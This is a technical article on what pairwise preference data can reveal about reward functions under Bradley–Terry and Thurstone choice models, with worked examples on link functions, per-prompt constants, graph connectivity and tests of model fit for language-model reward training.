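# What pairwise preferences reveal about rewards: identifiability in Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

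## Rewards, noisy choices and the meaning of identification

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the rater, judged better. AI developers collect thousands of these choices between responses written by a language model and use them to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). Two statistical models relate the reward to the rater's choice: the Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Identifiability concerns how much an analyst could work out about the reward from an unlimited number of choices and nothing else.

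### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers build most reward models by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the choices usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

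During training, the model scores both responses in a pair. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts the difference between the scores into the predicted probability that the rater picks the first response. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for one pair is −log σ(d), where d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Two equal scores give a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. Scores of 5 for the preferred response and 3 for the other give about 0.13, and so do scores of 105 and 103. In a small example from *OR Else* (2026), a reward model with about a million trainable parameters learned from 8,000 pairs in three passes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this training method as maximum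 likelihood for a binary logit, a standard model in economics of choice between two options.

A reward model is useful because it can score responses that nobody has compared, and a language model in training writes new responses faster than raters can judge them. Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to the behaviour of agents, with raters choosing between short video clips.

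A ranking of responses would not be enough to train the language model, because training averages the reward over many possible responses and, in the usual set-up, trades it off against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Both operations depend on the size of the reward, so it matters whether the choices determine that size.

### From noise to choice probabilities

A rater shown the same two responses a month apart may choose differently. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone modeled this inconsistency by assuming that the impression a thing makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer chooses whichever thing makes the stronger impression at the time. Economists call the general idea random utility.

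Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B). On a given occasion the rater perceives r(A) + ε(A) and r(B) + ε(B), where the ε terms are random noise, and chooses the response with the larger total. A wins when

r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B), which rearranges to ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B).

The left side of the rearranged inequality is random and the right side is a fixed number. The probability that a random quantity falls below a fixed number is, by definition, its distribution function at that number. So, as long as exact ties have probability zero,

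P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)),

where F is the distribution function of the noise difference ε(B) − ε(A). This F is the link. It turns a reward difference into a choice probability, and every assumption about the noise sits inside it. If the two noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric about zero. Equal rewards then give a probability of one half, and F(−t) = 1 − F(t).

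*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents current reward learning in this form, where each choice of noise gives a different F and so a different training objective. Developers sometimes adjust the link. For example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* added a constant chance that the rater errs, so the predicted probability of a preference does not approach 1 however large the difference in reward.

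The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that turns up as the limit for the largest of many random draws. Its distribution function is exp(−exp(−z)). Write a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)). The perceived value of A then falls below z with probability exp(−a·exp(−z)), and that of B with probability exp(−b·exp(−z)). A wins if it lands at some level z while B lands below z. Multiplying A's density at z by B's probability of being lower, and adding up over all z, gives

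P(A chosen over B) = ∫ a·exp(−z)·exp(−(a + b)·exp(−z)) dz = a/(a + b).

The integrand is a/(a + b) times the density of another Gumbel variable, and a density integrates to 1, so the integral equals a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives σ(r(A) − r(B)), the logistic formula that reward-model training uses. The log-odds of choosing A over B therefore equal the reward difference. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents this derivation alongside about two dozen other derivations of the formula from quite different starting points.

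Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. The difference of two independent normal variables, each with standard deviation s, is itself normal, with standard deviation s√2. Hence

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B))/(s√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Thurstone listed five cases of the law, and this one, with equal noise for everything on the list, is Case V, the simplest. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

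The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are hard to tell apart in practice. For a reward difference of 1, Bradley–Terry gives a probability of 0.73, and a Thurstone model whose normal noise has the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry's Gumbel noise gives 0.71. For a difference of 3, both give 0.95. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, compared choosing between the models to choosing between logits and probits in biological assay, and reported that their results in applications were very similar.

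Only the difference of the noise terms enters F, so anything that shifts both perceived values equally cancels. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood, to whom both handwriting specimens look better than usual. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that such a shared disturbance does not affect choices, and that some noise distributions other than the Gumbel also have exactly logistic differences. An analyst with a complete table of pairwise choice probabilities therefore could not determine the distribution of the noise on a single response. This ambiguity does not affect what the analyst can learn about the reward, because all these versions have the same F.

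Researchers in different fields arrived at the two models separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula was discovered more than once. Thurstone worked with handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula for chess, and Bradley and Terry found it again independently in 1952. Bradley came to the problem from taste tests, where people with tired palates can handle two samples better than many. An example in the 1952 paper has two judges comparing roast pork from hogs on three diets. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula without using noise, from an axiom that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. He noticed that its predictions for pairs were almost the same as those of Thurstone's Case V. Within a few years, Holman and Marley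 derived the formula from Gumbel noise. Yellott remarked that if Thurstone had chosen the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom some thirty years early.

### Identification as a question about unlimited data

Bradley reproduces the results of a taste test on four variations of one product. Tasters compared the first variation with the second 140 times and preferred the first in 28 of those comparisons, or 20 per cent. The standard error of that share is about 3.4 percentage points. It would fall to about a third of a point with a hundred times as many comparisons, and would keep shrinking as the data grew.

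Suppose the analyst knows every choice probability exactly, so there is no sampling error. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is a failure of identification, and more choices of the same kind will not reduce it.

Two rewards are observationally equivalent when they give the same choice probability for every pair. Choices identify the reward completely if no two different rewards are equivalent. That never happens here, since scores of 5 and 3 give the same choice probability as scores of 105 and 103. A weaker but more useful property is that choices identify the reward up to some kind of transformation, which means that two rewards are equivalent exactly when a transformation of that kind turns one into the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies a similar test to preference models, in which an infinite, exhaustive set of choices must hold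 enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. This test assesses only the preference model, not the learning algorithm.

More data and bigger models can reduce sampling error and improve fit, but they don't help with identification. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which raters pay more attention to some pairs than others and also lean towards default answers. Any rewards can fit the choice probabilities perfectly, given some set of defaults. A larger neural network cannot find the true reward in this case, because the data are equally consistent with every other reward. The result does allow a separate default for every pair, which is a lot of freedom. How much the choices identify always depends on how much freedom the analyst allows in the rest of the model.

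### Three ways to change the numbers

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have rewards 1, 2 and 4. The table transforms them in three ways.

| Reward | A | B | C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, r | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Additive shift, r + 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Positive affine, 2r + 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
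| Increasing, 12 − 8/r | 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

An additive shift adds the same constant to every reward. It leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the choice probabilities don't change either, whatever the link. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. A score of 5 on a tax question and 3 on a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer was better. Bradley and Terry wrote their model in terms of positive "worths", the a and b of the derivation above. These are exponentials of the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward multiplies every worth by the same positive factor.

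A positive affine transformation multiplies every reward by the same positive number and then adds a constant. This multiplies the differences between rewards by that number, so the ratios of those differences stay the same. Suppose B's reward is 1 above A's and C's is 2 above B's. After doubling, the step from B to C is still twice the step from A to B. Under the standard logistic link, doubling the rewards alone would be visible in the data, because B's chance of beating A would rise from 0.73 to 0.88. Doubling the noise as well returns it to 0.73. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) represents the size of the noise by a temperature and states that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

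The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the noise in advance, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) says this is why the model's reward is determined up to an additive constant. The reward is then measured in units of the rater's inconsistency. A difference of 1 means only that the rater favors the higher-reward option at odds of about 2.7 to 1. In 1927, Thurstone explicitly treated the origin of the scale as arbitrary and took the spread of one specimen as the unit.

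An increasing transformation preserves the order of the rewards but can make the gaps between them any size. The last row of the table uses 12 − 8/r, which rises with r as long as rewards are positive. C still ranks above B and B above A, but the gap between A and B is now larger than the gap between B and C. The final column shows why this matters for training a language model. A model that answers A half the time and C half the time has a higher average reward than one that always answers B in the first three rows, but a lower one in the last row, so optimising for the last row's rewards would select a different model.

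Every additive shift is a positive affine transformation, and every positive affine transformation is increasing. The more of these transformations the data cannot rule out, the less we know about the reward.

One rater's choices could come from rewards of either 1, 2 and 4 or 4, 8 and 10 under some assumptions about the noise, but not under others. Thurstone adopted the normal curve partly by definition, and called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". But he also held that experiments could show that the curve was wrong, because scale values obtained from different comparisons would then disagree. If he was right, an analyst who does not know the link, and assumes only that all pairs share it, may still learn something about the gaps between rewards. This is harder when the noise varies from one response to another, because two unequal steps on the scale can then produce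 the same share of choices, as *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows. The question is which of the three kinds of transformation the choice probabilities cannot rule out when the analyst knows the link, when the link is unknown but common to all pairs, and when the noise can differ from pair to pair.

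## A known link: turning probabilities into reward differences

An analyst who knows the link exactly can invert it to turn each choice probability into the difference between two rewards. These differences add up along chains of comparisons, leaving only an additive constant unknown for each group of responses that the comparisons connect. Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model has at least one unknown constant per prompt.

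### Inverting the link

A link that is continuous and strictly increasing has an inverse, F⁻¹, which takes a probability back to the reward difference behind it. Applying the inverse to both sides of P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)) gives

r(A) − r(B) = F⁻¹(P(A chosen over B)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, F⁻¹(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time, the log-odds are log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so A's reward is 1 above B's. In Thurstone's Case V, where each response has normal noise with standard deviation s, the reward difference is s√2·Φ⁻¹(p).

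If B also beats C 73.1 per cent of the time, A's reward must be 2 above C's, even if nobody has compared A with C. The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two that raters compared. In general, adding up the reward differences along a path in this graph gives the reward difference between its two ends.

The choice probabilities determine only these differences. Suppose two rewards, r and r′, both fit every choice probability. Because F is strictly increasing, r and r′ must have the same difference across every line, so r′ − r takes the same value at both ends of the line. It is therefore constant along any path, and so throughout each connected piece of the graph. Conversely, adding a constant to every reward in one piece leaves the difference across every line, and hence every probability, unchanged. Two rewards are thus observationally equivalent exactly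 when they differ by a constant on each connected piece. With n responses in c pieces, the choices determine n − c independent differences and leave c constants undetermined.

The inversion magnifies sampling errors when one response nearly always wins. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. Errors also build up along a path, although averaging over several paths between the same two responses can reduce them.

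### A separate constant for every prompt

For a reward model, each point of the graph is a prompt x paired with a response y. When a rater chooses between two answers to a tax question, that choice adds a line between those answers. No line joins a tax answer to a poem written for another prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + b(x) therefore give the same choice probabilities for any function b.

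In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work with records that each contain a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They note that the score is determined only up to a constant shift.

A dataset with 10,000 prompts and one pair of answers to each has 20,000 rewards. The choices determine the 10,000 differences within pairs but leave 10,000 additive constants free, one for each prompt. A prompt can have more than one free constant. If raters see four answers but compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the answers form two pieces, each with its own constant. One comparison between the pieces would join them and leave a single constant.

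These constants don't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, but they can change which answers a developer discards for scoring below a fixed threshold. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because b(x) cancels. If the same known link applies to every prompt, an analyst can also compare these differences across prompts, for example finding that the gap between two answers to a tax question is twice the gap between two poems written for another prompt.

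### What a shared network adds

A reward model uses the same network to compute scores for every prompt, so the scores for tax answers and poems appear to lie on a single scale. Limiting the reward to functions that the network can compute rules out some choices of b(x). But this limit is an assumption about the reward, and the raters' choices provide no evidence for it.

Suppose an analyst assumes that the reward is w times the length of the response. Comparisons between long and short answers then determine w, and the formula gives a 300-word tax answer and a 300-word poem the same reward. The rewards are equal only because the analyst left out b(x). A formula with a bonus of any size for tax questions would fit the choices equally well, because the bonus cancels whenever a rater compares two answers to the same question.

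*The Missing Coefficients* gives the general condition for identifying the weights when a reward is a weighted sum of several scores. The compared pairs must differ in enough independent directions to span the space of scores. Ten thousand pairs that differ only in length contain no information about the weight on politeness. In the paper's Bayesian method, the likelihood contains no direct information about directions in which the pairs don't differ, so estimates there depend on the analyst's prior.

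A network also has to make up for having very few judgments per pair. The inversion needs a probability, but a single choice shows only which response won. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that standard training has to rely on the model generalizing between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is. The network in effect pools similar pairs, and its design determines which pairs count as similar.

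Pukdee and colleagues propose the "connectivity degree" to measure how tightly a dataset pins down the rewards in a given class. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of rewards f and g in the class. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between f and g about the reward differences on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, so a per-prompt constant does not count as disagreement. The connectivity degree is zero if two rewards agree on every compared pair but disagree about the test responses. When every response has its own free score, it reduces to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

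To try the measure on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward layer for each of four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset and frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four layers on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset that they had relabelled with another reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Learned margin | Accuracy (%) |
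|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and the UltraFeedback model had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences. Accuracy also measures only whether the model orders two responses correctly, so it gives little information about the size of the gap between them.

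### Connected and strongly connected graphs

With exact probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, a connected graph is enough to identify the rewards up to one constant. With finite data, however, finite estimates of the rewards may not exist. If A beat B in all ten of their comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as r(A) − r(B) grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this as a drawback of the model, which can arise when some estimated probabilities equal 0 or 1.

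In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford proved exactly when the data give a unique finite estimate, once the analyst has fixed the additive constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates his theorem using a graph with an arrow from one response to another whenever a rater preferred the first to the second at least once. The estimate exists and is unique exactly when the graph is strongly connected, which means that a path along the arrows leads from every response to every other. Three choices can be enough to connect three responses. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, the arrows form a loop and the estimate gives all three the same reward.

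Connectedness depends on which pairs the raters saw, while strong connectedness also depends on what they chose. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) points out that an analyst can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. More data usually help, because once each response in every compared pair has beaten the other at least once, every line has arrows in both directions, so a connected graph is also strongly connected.

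*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the probability that, in at least one compared pair, the same response wins every comparison. The bound is n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where n is the number of responses, L is the number of comparisons of each compared pair, and κ is the ratio of the largest worth to the smallest. A worth is the exponential of a reward. For three responses with logistic rewards 2, 1 and 0, κ is about 7.4, and the bound is 0.47 with 20 comparisons per pair and about 0.01 with 50. However, more comparisons of the same pairs cannot connect a disconnected graph.

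When raters judge a pair only once, no recorded choice favors the losing response. If each response had its own free score, training on one such pair per prompt would push the two scores apart without limit, because the penalty −log σ(d) keeps falling as their difference d grows. Reward models avoid this because the same parameters must fit many conflicting choices and because developers stop training after a few passes. The size of the score differences therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

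### The unit of reward

The link is known only if both the shape and the spread of the noise are known. The probability of choosing A over B is F((r(A) − r(B))/τ), where F has a known shape and the temperature τ sets the spread. If τ is unknown, an analyst can recover only (r(A) − r(B))/τ, so on a connected graph the choices identify the reward up to a positive affine transformation.

The Missing Coefficients removes this ambiguity by convention. It models a user's reward as a weighted sum of standardized scores, with weights w, and shows that the choice probabilities depend only on β = w/τ. The paper requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. If the compared pairs span the space of scores, this gives

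τ = 1/(sum of the entries of β) and w = τβ.

A user with β = (1.5, 0.5) gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.5. A user with β = (3, 1) gets the same weights and a temperature of 0.25. The second user may choose more consistently or may care twice as much about everything, and the choices fit both explanations. When we require the weights to add up to 1, we treat the whole difference as a difference in consistency.

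There is also a practical reason to estimate the temperature τ. The paper rescales the score differences to lie between −1 and 1, so fixing τ at 1 would keep every predicted probability between 0.27 and 0.73, however clear the user's preference.

*An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) proved a similar result for a related method, in which people sort items into ordered categories. If the noise distributions share a known shape but can differ in mean and spread, the scale is unique up to a linear transformation. If they can have any shape, every dataset fits the model, and only the order of the category boundaries is determined.

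An unknown spread changes only the unit, but other mistakes about the link can distort the ratios of reward differences. Suppose raters answer at random one time in ten and otherwise follow the logistic model. An analyst who ignores the random answers and computes log-odds will get 0.89 for a true difference of 1 and 1.68 for a true difference of 2, and no change of unit can correct both numbers.

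### Checking the link on a triangle

If raters compare all three pairs among A, B and C, the differences around the triangle must cancel:

F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C)) + F⁻¹(P(C over A)) = 0.

An analyst can therefore test an assumed link. The test works even when the spread is unknown, because dividing every term by the same τ leaves a sum of zero unchanged. A full set of comparisons among n responses has n(n − 1)/2 probabilities but only n − 1 free reward differences, which leaves one independent check for three responses and 36 for ten.

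This answers an old objection to Thurstone's method. The psychologist S. S. Stevens complained that using variability to equalize the units of a scale "smacks of a kind of magic", because it rests on an assumed normal distribution. Adams and Messick replied that the assumption is testable. In their sorting method, an analyst converts the share of each item's judgments that fall below each category boundary into a normal score. If the model is right, plotting the scores for any two items against each other gives a straight line.

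Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests cannot detect a misfit on a graph with no closed loops, called a tree, because the fitted scores reproduce every observed difference exactly. A preference dataset with one pair of answers per prompt consists of isolated lines, so with a free score for each response, the logistic and normal links both fit it perfectly. Testing the link on such data requires extra assumptions about how rewards vary across prompts.

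Singh and Davidov mainly study graded outcomes, such as winning margins. They fit a score to each item and add up the squared gaps between the observed and predicted differences. In one simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, this test detected a planted inconsistency 82 per cent of the time. A classical test, published by Kendall and Smith in 1940, detected it 8 per cent of the time. It counts cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It can easily miss a wrong link, because the differences may fail to add up even when the order is consistent. Singh and Davidov also give a Bradley–Terry version of their test, but they consider finding a more powerful one for binary choices an open problem.

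Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether binary choices fit a given link, provided the link meets some smoothness conditions. They estimate the rewards from half of the data and compare the predicted probabilities with the choices in the other half. When raters compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where misfit means roughly the typical error in a probability. Halving this smallest misfit takes four times as many comparisons per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) finds that testing the Bradley–Terry model needs about as much data as estimating it.

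Makur and Singh applied their test to a public chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two language models. They repeated it over many random splits of the data, with a threshold that a correct link should exceed about 5 per cent of the time. For small groups of the most frequently compared models, both the logistic and the normal link exceeded it in about 10 per cent of splits. With 21 models, they exceeded it in around 60 per cent.

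Since both links failed, the choice between them is probably not the main problem. The test also accounted for answer order, so a habit of favoring the first answer would count as a misfit. More generally, a failed test may mean that the link is wrong, or that no single reward explains the choices under any link.

### Telling logistic from normal

Suppose the true link is logistic and A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. An analyst who wrongly assumes a normal link can match the first two probabilities exactly by setting each reward difference to 0.616, the normal score for 0.731. These differences add up to 1.232, which implies that A beats C with probability 0.891, one percentage point too high.

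On the normal scale, the reward difference between A and C is 1.232 when computed through B and 1.179 when computed from the direct comparison, a gap of 0.053. With N comparisons of each pair, the standard error of this gap is about 2.5/√N. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects a real gap four times in five if the gap is 2.8 standard errors wide. Detecting this error that reliably would therefore take about 17,500 comparisons per pair, or about 52,000 in total for just three responses.

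The two links differ most in how often they predict upsets between very unequal responses, so wider spacing makes the test easier.

| True rewards | Adjacent pairs | A over C, logistic | A over C, normal | Comparisons needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.891 | about 17,500 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.991 | about 1,700 |

With rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, C beats A about twice as often as the normal link predicts, so a tenth of the data is enough to tell the two links apart. Comparing more responses also helps, because every extra set of three responses compared in pairs adds a check on the link.

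Other links are also possible. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, builds a family of links from competitions between gamma random variables, like two players racing to score r points. Setting r to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and letting r grow without limit gives Thurstone's. Links in between are even harder to tell apart. Stern later asked in the title of another paper whether all linear paired comparison models are empirically equivalent. The triangle shows that the logistic and normal links are not equivalent in principle, although telling them apart can take thousands of comparisons per pair.

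### The ratio condition for Bradley–Terry

For the logistic link, the triangle test can be written in terms of odds. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds around any closed loop must multiply to 1. In the example, the odds are 2.72 for A over B, 2.72 for B over C and 0.135 for C over A, and their product is 1. If the normal link were true instead, with probabilities of 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.891 for A over C, the product would be 0.90.

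Pukdee and colleagues state the condition for a whole dataset. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record contains prompt x, preferred response y and rejected response y′. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the choice probabilities exactly when some strictly positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y)/h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. The function h plays the role of Bradley and Terry's worth, and its logarithm is the reward. Because h must be positive and finite, the condition rules out pairs in which one response always wins.

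The way developers build a dataset can guarantee this condition. Suppose that, for each prompt, they draw the preferred response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draw the rejected response from another, p₋. The prompt's own probability cancels from the ratio, leaving

p₊(y | x)p₋(y′ | x) / (p₊(y′ | x)p₋(y | x)).

This has the required form, with h = p₊/p₋. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that, conversely, whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits, some dataset built this way has the same choice probabilities.

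A developer might, for instance, take all preferred answers from a strong language model and all rejected ones from a weak model. If the strong model writes an answer 6 per cent of the time and the weak model 2 per cent, the answer's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, plus the usual constant for the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, although no rater has compared the answers and the reward measures only which model is more likely to have written the answer. The model is no longer guaranteed to fit if developers produce each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are not independent draws.

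## An unknown link shared by all pairs: when more than the ordering survives

The common-link model assumes that P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), where the link F is an unknown, strictly increasing function shared by all pairs of responses. Economists also call it strong utility or a strong Fechner model. Because F is increasing, a higher choice probability always means a larger reward difference, so we can use the choice probabilities to rank the reward differences as well as the responses. If the responses are varied enough, the ranking of the differences determines the reward up to a positive affine transformation.

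### Why only the ordering seems to survive

A common view is that an unknown increasing link leaves only the ordering. Under any symmetric link, a probability above one half shows which response has the higher reward, but the reward difference that produces a probability of 0.73 depends on the link. Economists have long held a similar view of choice in general, called ordinalism. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes it as the doctrine that choices show only how a person orders the options. Any increasing transformation of a utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward, then fits the choices as well as the original. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that acts of choice could not express how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, and that only introspection or questioning could support such claims.

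Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, assume a single unknown link and train an agent using only the sign of each estimated difference between two versions of it. The sign shows which version is better, but not by how much. This is enough for their purpose, but it leaves some of the information in the choices unused.

The ordinalist view is correct when choices contain no noise. A rater who always picks the response with the higher reward produces only probabilities of 0 and 1, and every increasing transformation of the reward predicts the same choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noiseless comparisons of an agent's behaviour reveal only the ordering, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which gives the logistic link, also reveal information about the size of reward differences.

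When choices are noisy, a change of link can offset some transformations of the reward but not others. With the earlier rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C and a logistic link, B beats A 73.1 per cent of the time and C beats B 88.1 per cent of the time. If an increasing transformation changes the rewards to 4, 8 and 10, a link that gives the same probabilities would have to map a difference of 4 to 0.731 and a difference of 2 to 0.881, which no increasing function does. Doubling the original rewards can be offset, because replacing the link F(t) with F(t/2) gives the original probabilities.

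### Ranking the gaps

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function without mentioning a link. It is a function u such that, for any four options,

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak connect the definition to an old adage from the study of sensation, that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never. Someone who always takes six cents over five, and always takes a large sum over nothing, has a choice probability of 1 in both cases. Without the exception, the definition would make the two gaps in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call intuitively absurd. They therefore assume that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. When a pair has a probability of 1, an analyst can sometimes still measure the gap by adding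 up smaller gaps through intermediate responses.

### Three, four and five responses

The choices cannot determine the zero or the unit of the reward scale, so we can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Let A, B and C have rewards 0, a and 1, and suppose B beats A with probability 0.731, C beats B with probability 0.881 and C beats A with probability 0.953. These are the logistic probabilities for rewards of 1, 2 and 4, so the true value of a is 1/3.

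Since C beats B more often than B beats A, the upper gap is larger: 1 − a > a, so a is less than 1/2. Every value of a between 0 and 1/2 fits these probabilities. Pick any such value. The link must satisfy

F(0) = 0.5, F(a) = 0.731, F(1 − a) = 0.881 and F(1) = 0.953.

The numbers 0, a, 1 − a and 1 are in increasing order, and so are the four probabilities, so joining the points with straight lines gives a strictly increasing link. The rule F(−t) = 1 − F(t) extends it to negative differences. The identified set (all rewards that fit the choice probabilities) therefore consists of every a between 0 and 1/2. The ordering alone would allow any a between 0 and 1, while a logistic link with unknown spread would give exactly a = 1/3.

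Only the order of the three probabilities matters for this result, so values of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.99 would leave the same range for a. Davidson and Marschak show that, for three options, a utility function exists exactly when the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of those two probabilities.

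Now add a fourth response, D, whose true reward d is 0.6 on this scale. The analyst does not know d. The table lists the six choice probabilities from smallest to largest.

| Comparison | Probability | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| D over B | 0.690 | d − a |
| B over A | 0.731 | a |
| C over D | 0.769 | 1 − d |
| D over A | 0.858 | d |
| C over B | 0.881 | 1 − a |
| C over A | 0.953 | 1 |

The differences must increase down the table. The first two rows therefore give d < 2a, and the third and fourth give d > 1/2. Together these narrow the range for a from between 0 and 1/2 to between 1/4 and 1/2.

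A fifth response, E, with a true reward of 0.15, lowers the upper limit on a. E beats A with probability 0.611, B beats E with probability 0.634, and D beats B with probability 0.690, so the reward gap grows from A–E to E–B to B–D. The first two gaps add up to a, so the gap from E to B is more than half of a. The gap from B to D is larger still, so d is greater than 3a/2. But d is also less than 1 − a, because C beats D more often than B beats A. Hence 3a/2 < 1 − a, which gives a < 2/5. With all five responses, a must lie between 1/4 and 2/5.

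How much another response helps depends on its reward. If D's true reward had been 0.7, adding D would have left the range for a at 0 to 1/2. If it had been exactly 2/3, C would have beaten D, D would have beaten B, and B would have beaten A, all with the same probability, 0.731. These three equal gaps would have fixed a at 1/3. Having more responses with equally spaced rewards fixes points across the whole scale. With eleven responses in ten equal steps, any further response falls between two neighbours, so its reward is known to within a tenth of the range.

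These calculations assume exact probabilities. By the standard used earlier to separate the logistic and normal links, distinguishing 0.881 from 0.731 takes about 105 comparisons of each pair, and distinguishing 0.769 from 0.731 takes about 2,100. Narrowing the identified set takes more and more comparisons, because it eventually requires ranking gaps that are almost equal.

### A proof for rewards that fill an interval

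Suppose that the rewards of the available responses fill an interval of length L, so that every number in the interval is the reward of some response. Suppose also that two explanations fit the choices perfectly, one with reward r and link F, the other with reward r′ and link G:

F(r(A) − r(B)) = G(r′(A) − r′(B)) for every pair.

Applying the inverse of G to both sides gives

r′(A) − r′(B) = m(r(A) − r(B)), where m(t) = G⁻¹(F(t)).

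Both links are strictly increasing, so m is too. One set of reward differences is therefore an increasing function of the other. So far m could have any increasing shape.

Now take three responses and write s for r(A) − r(B) and t for r(B) − r(C). The difference between A and C is s + t under the first reward. Under the second, it is the sum of the differences from A to B and from B to C. Hence

m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).

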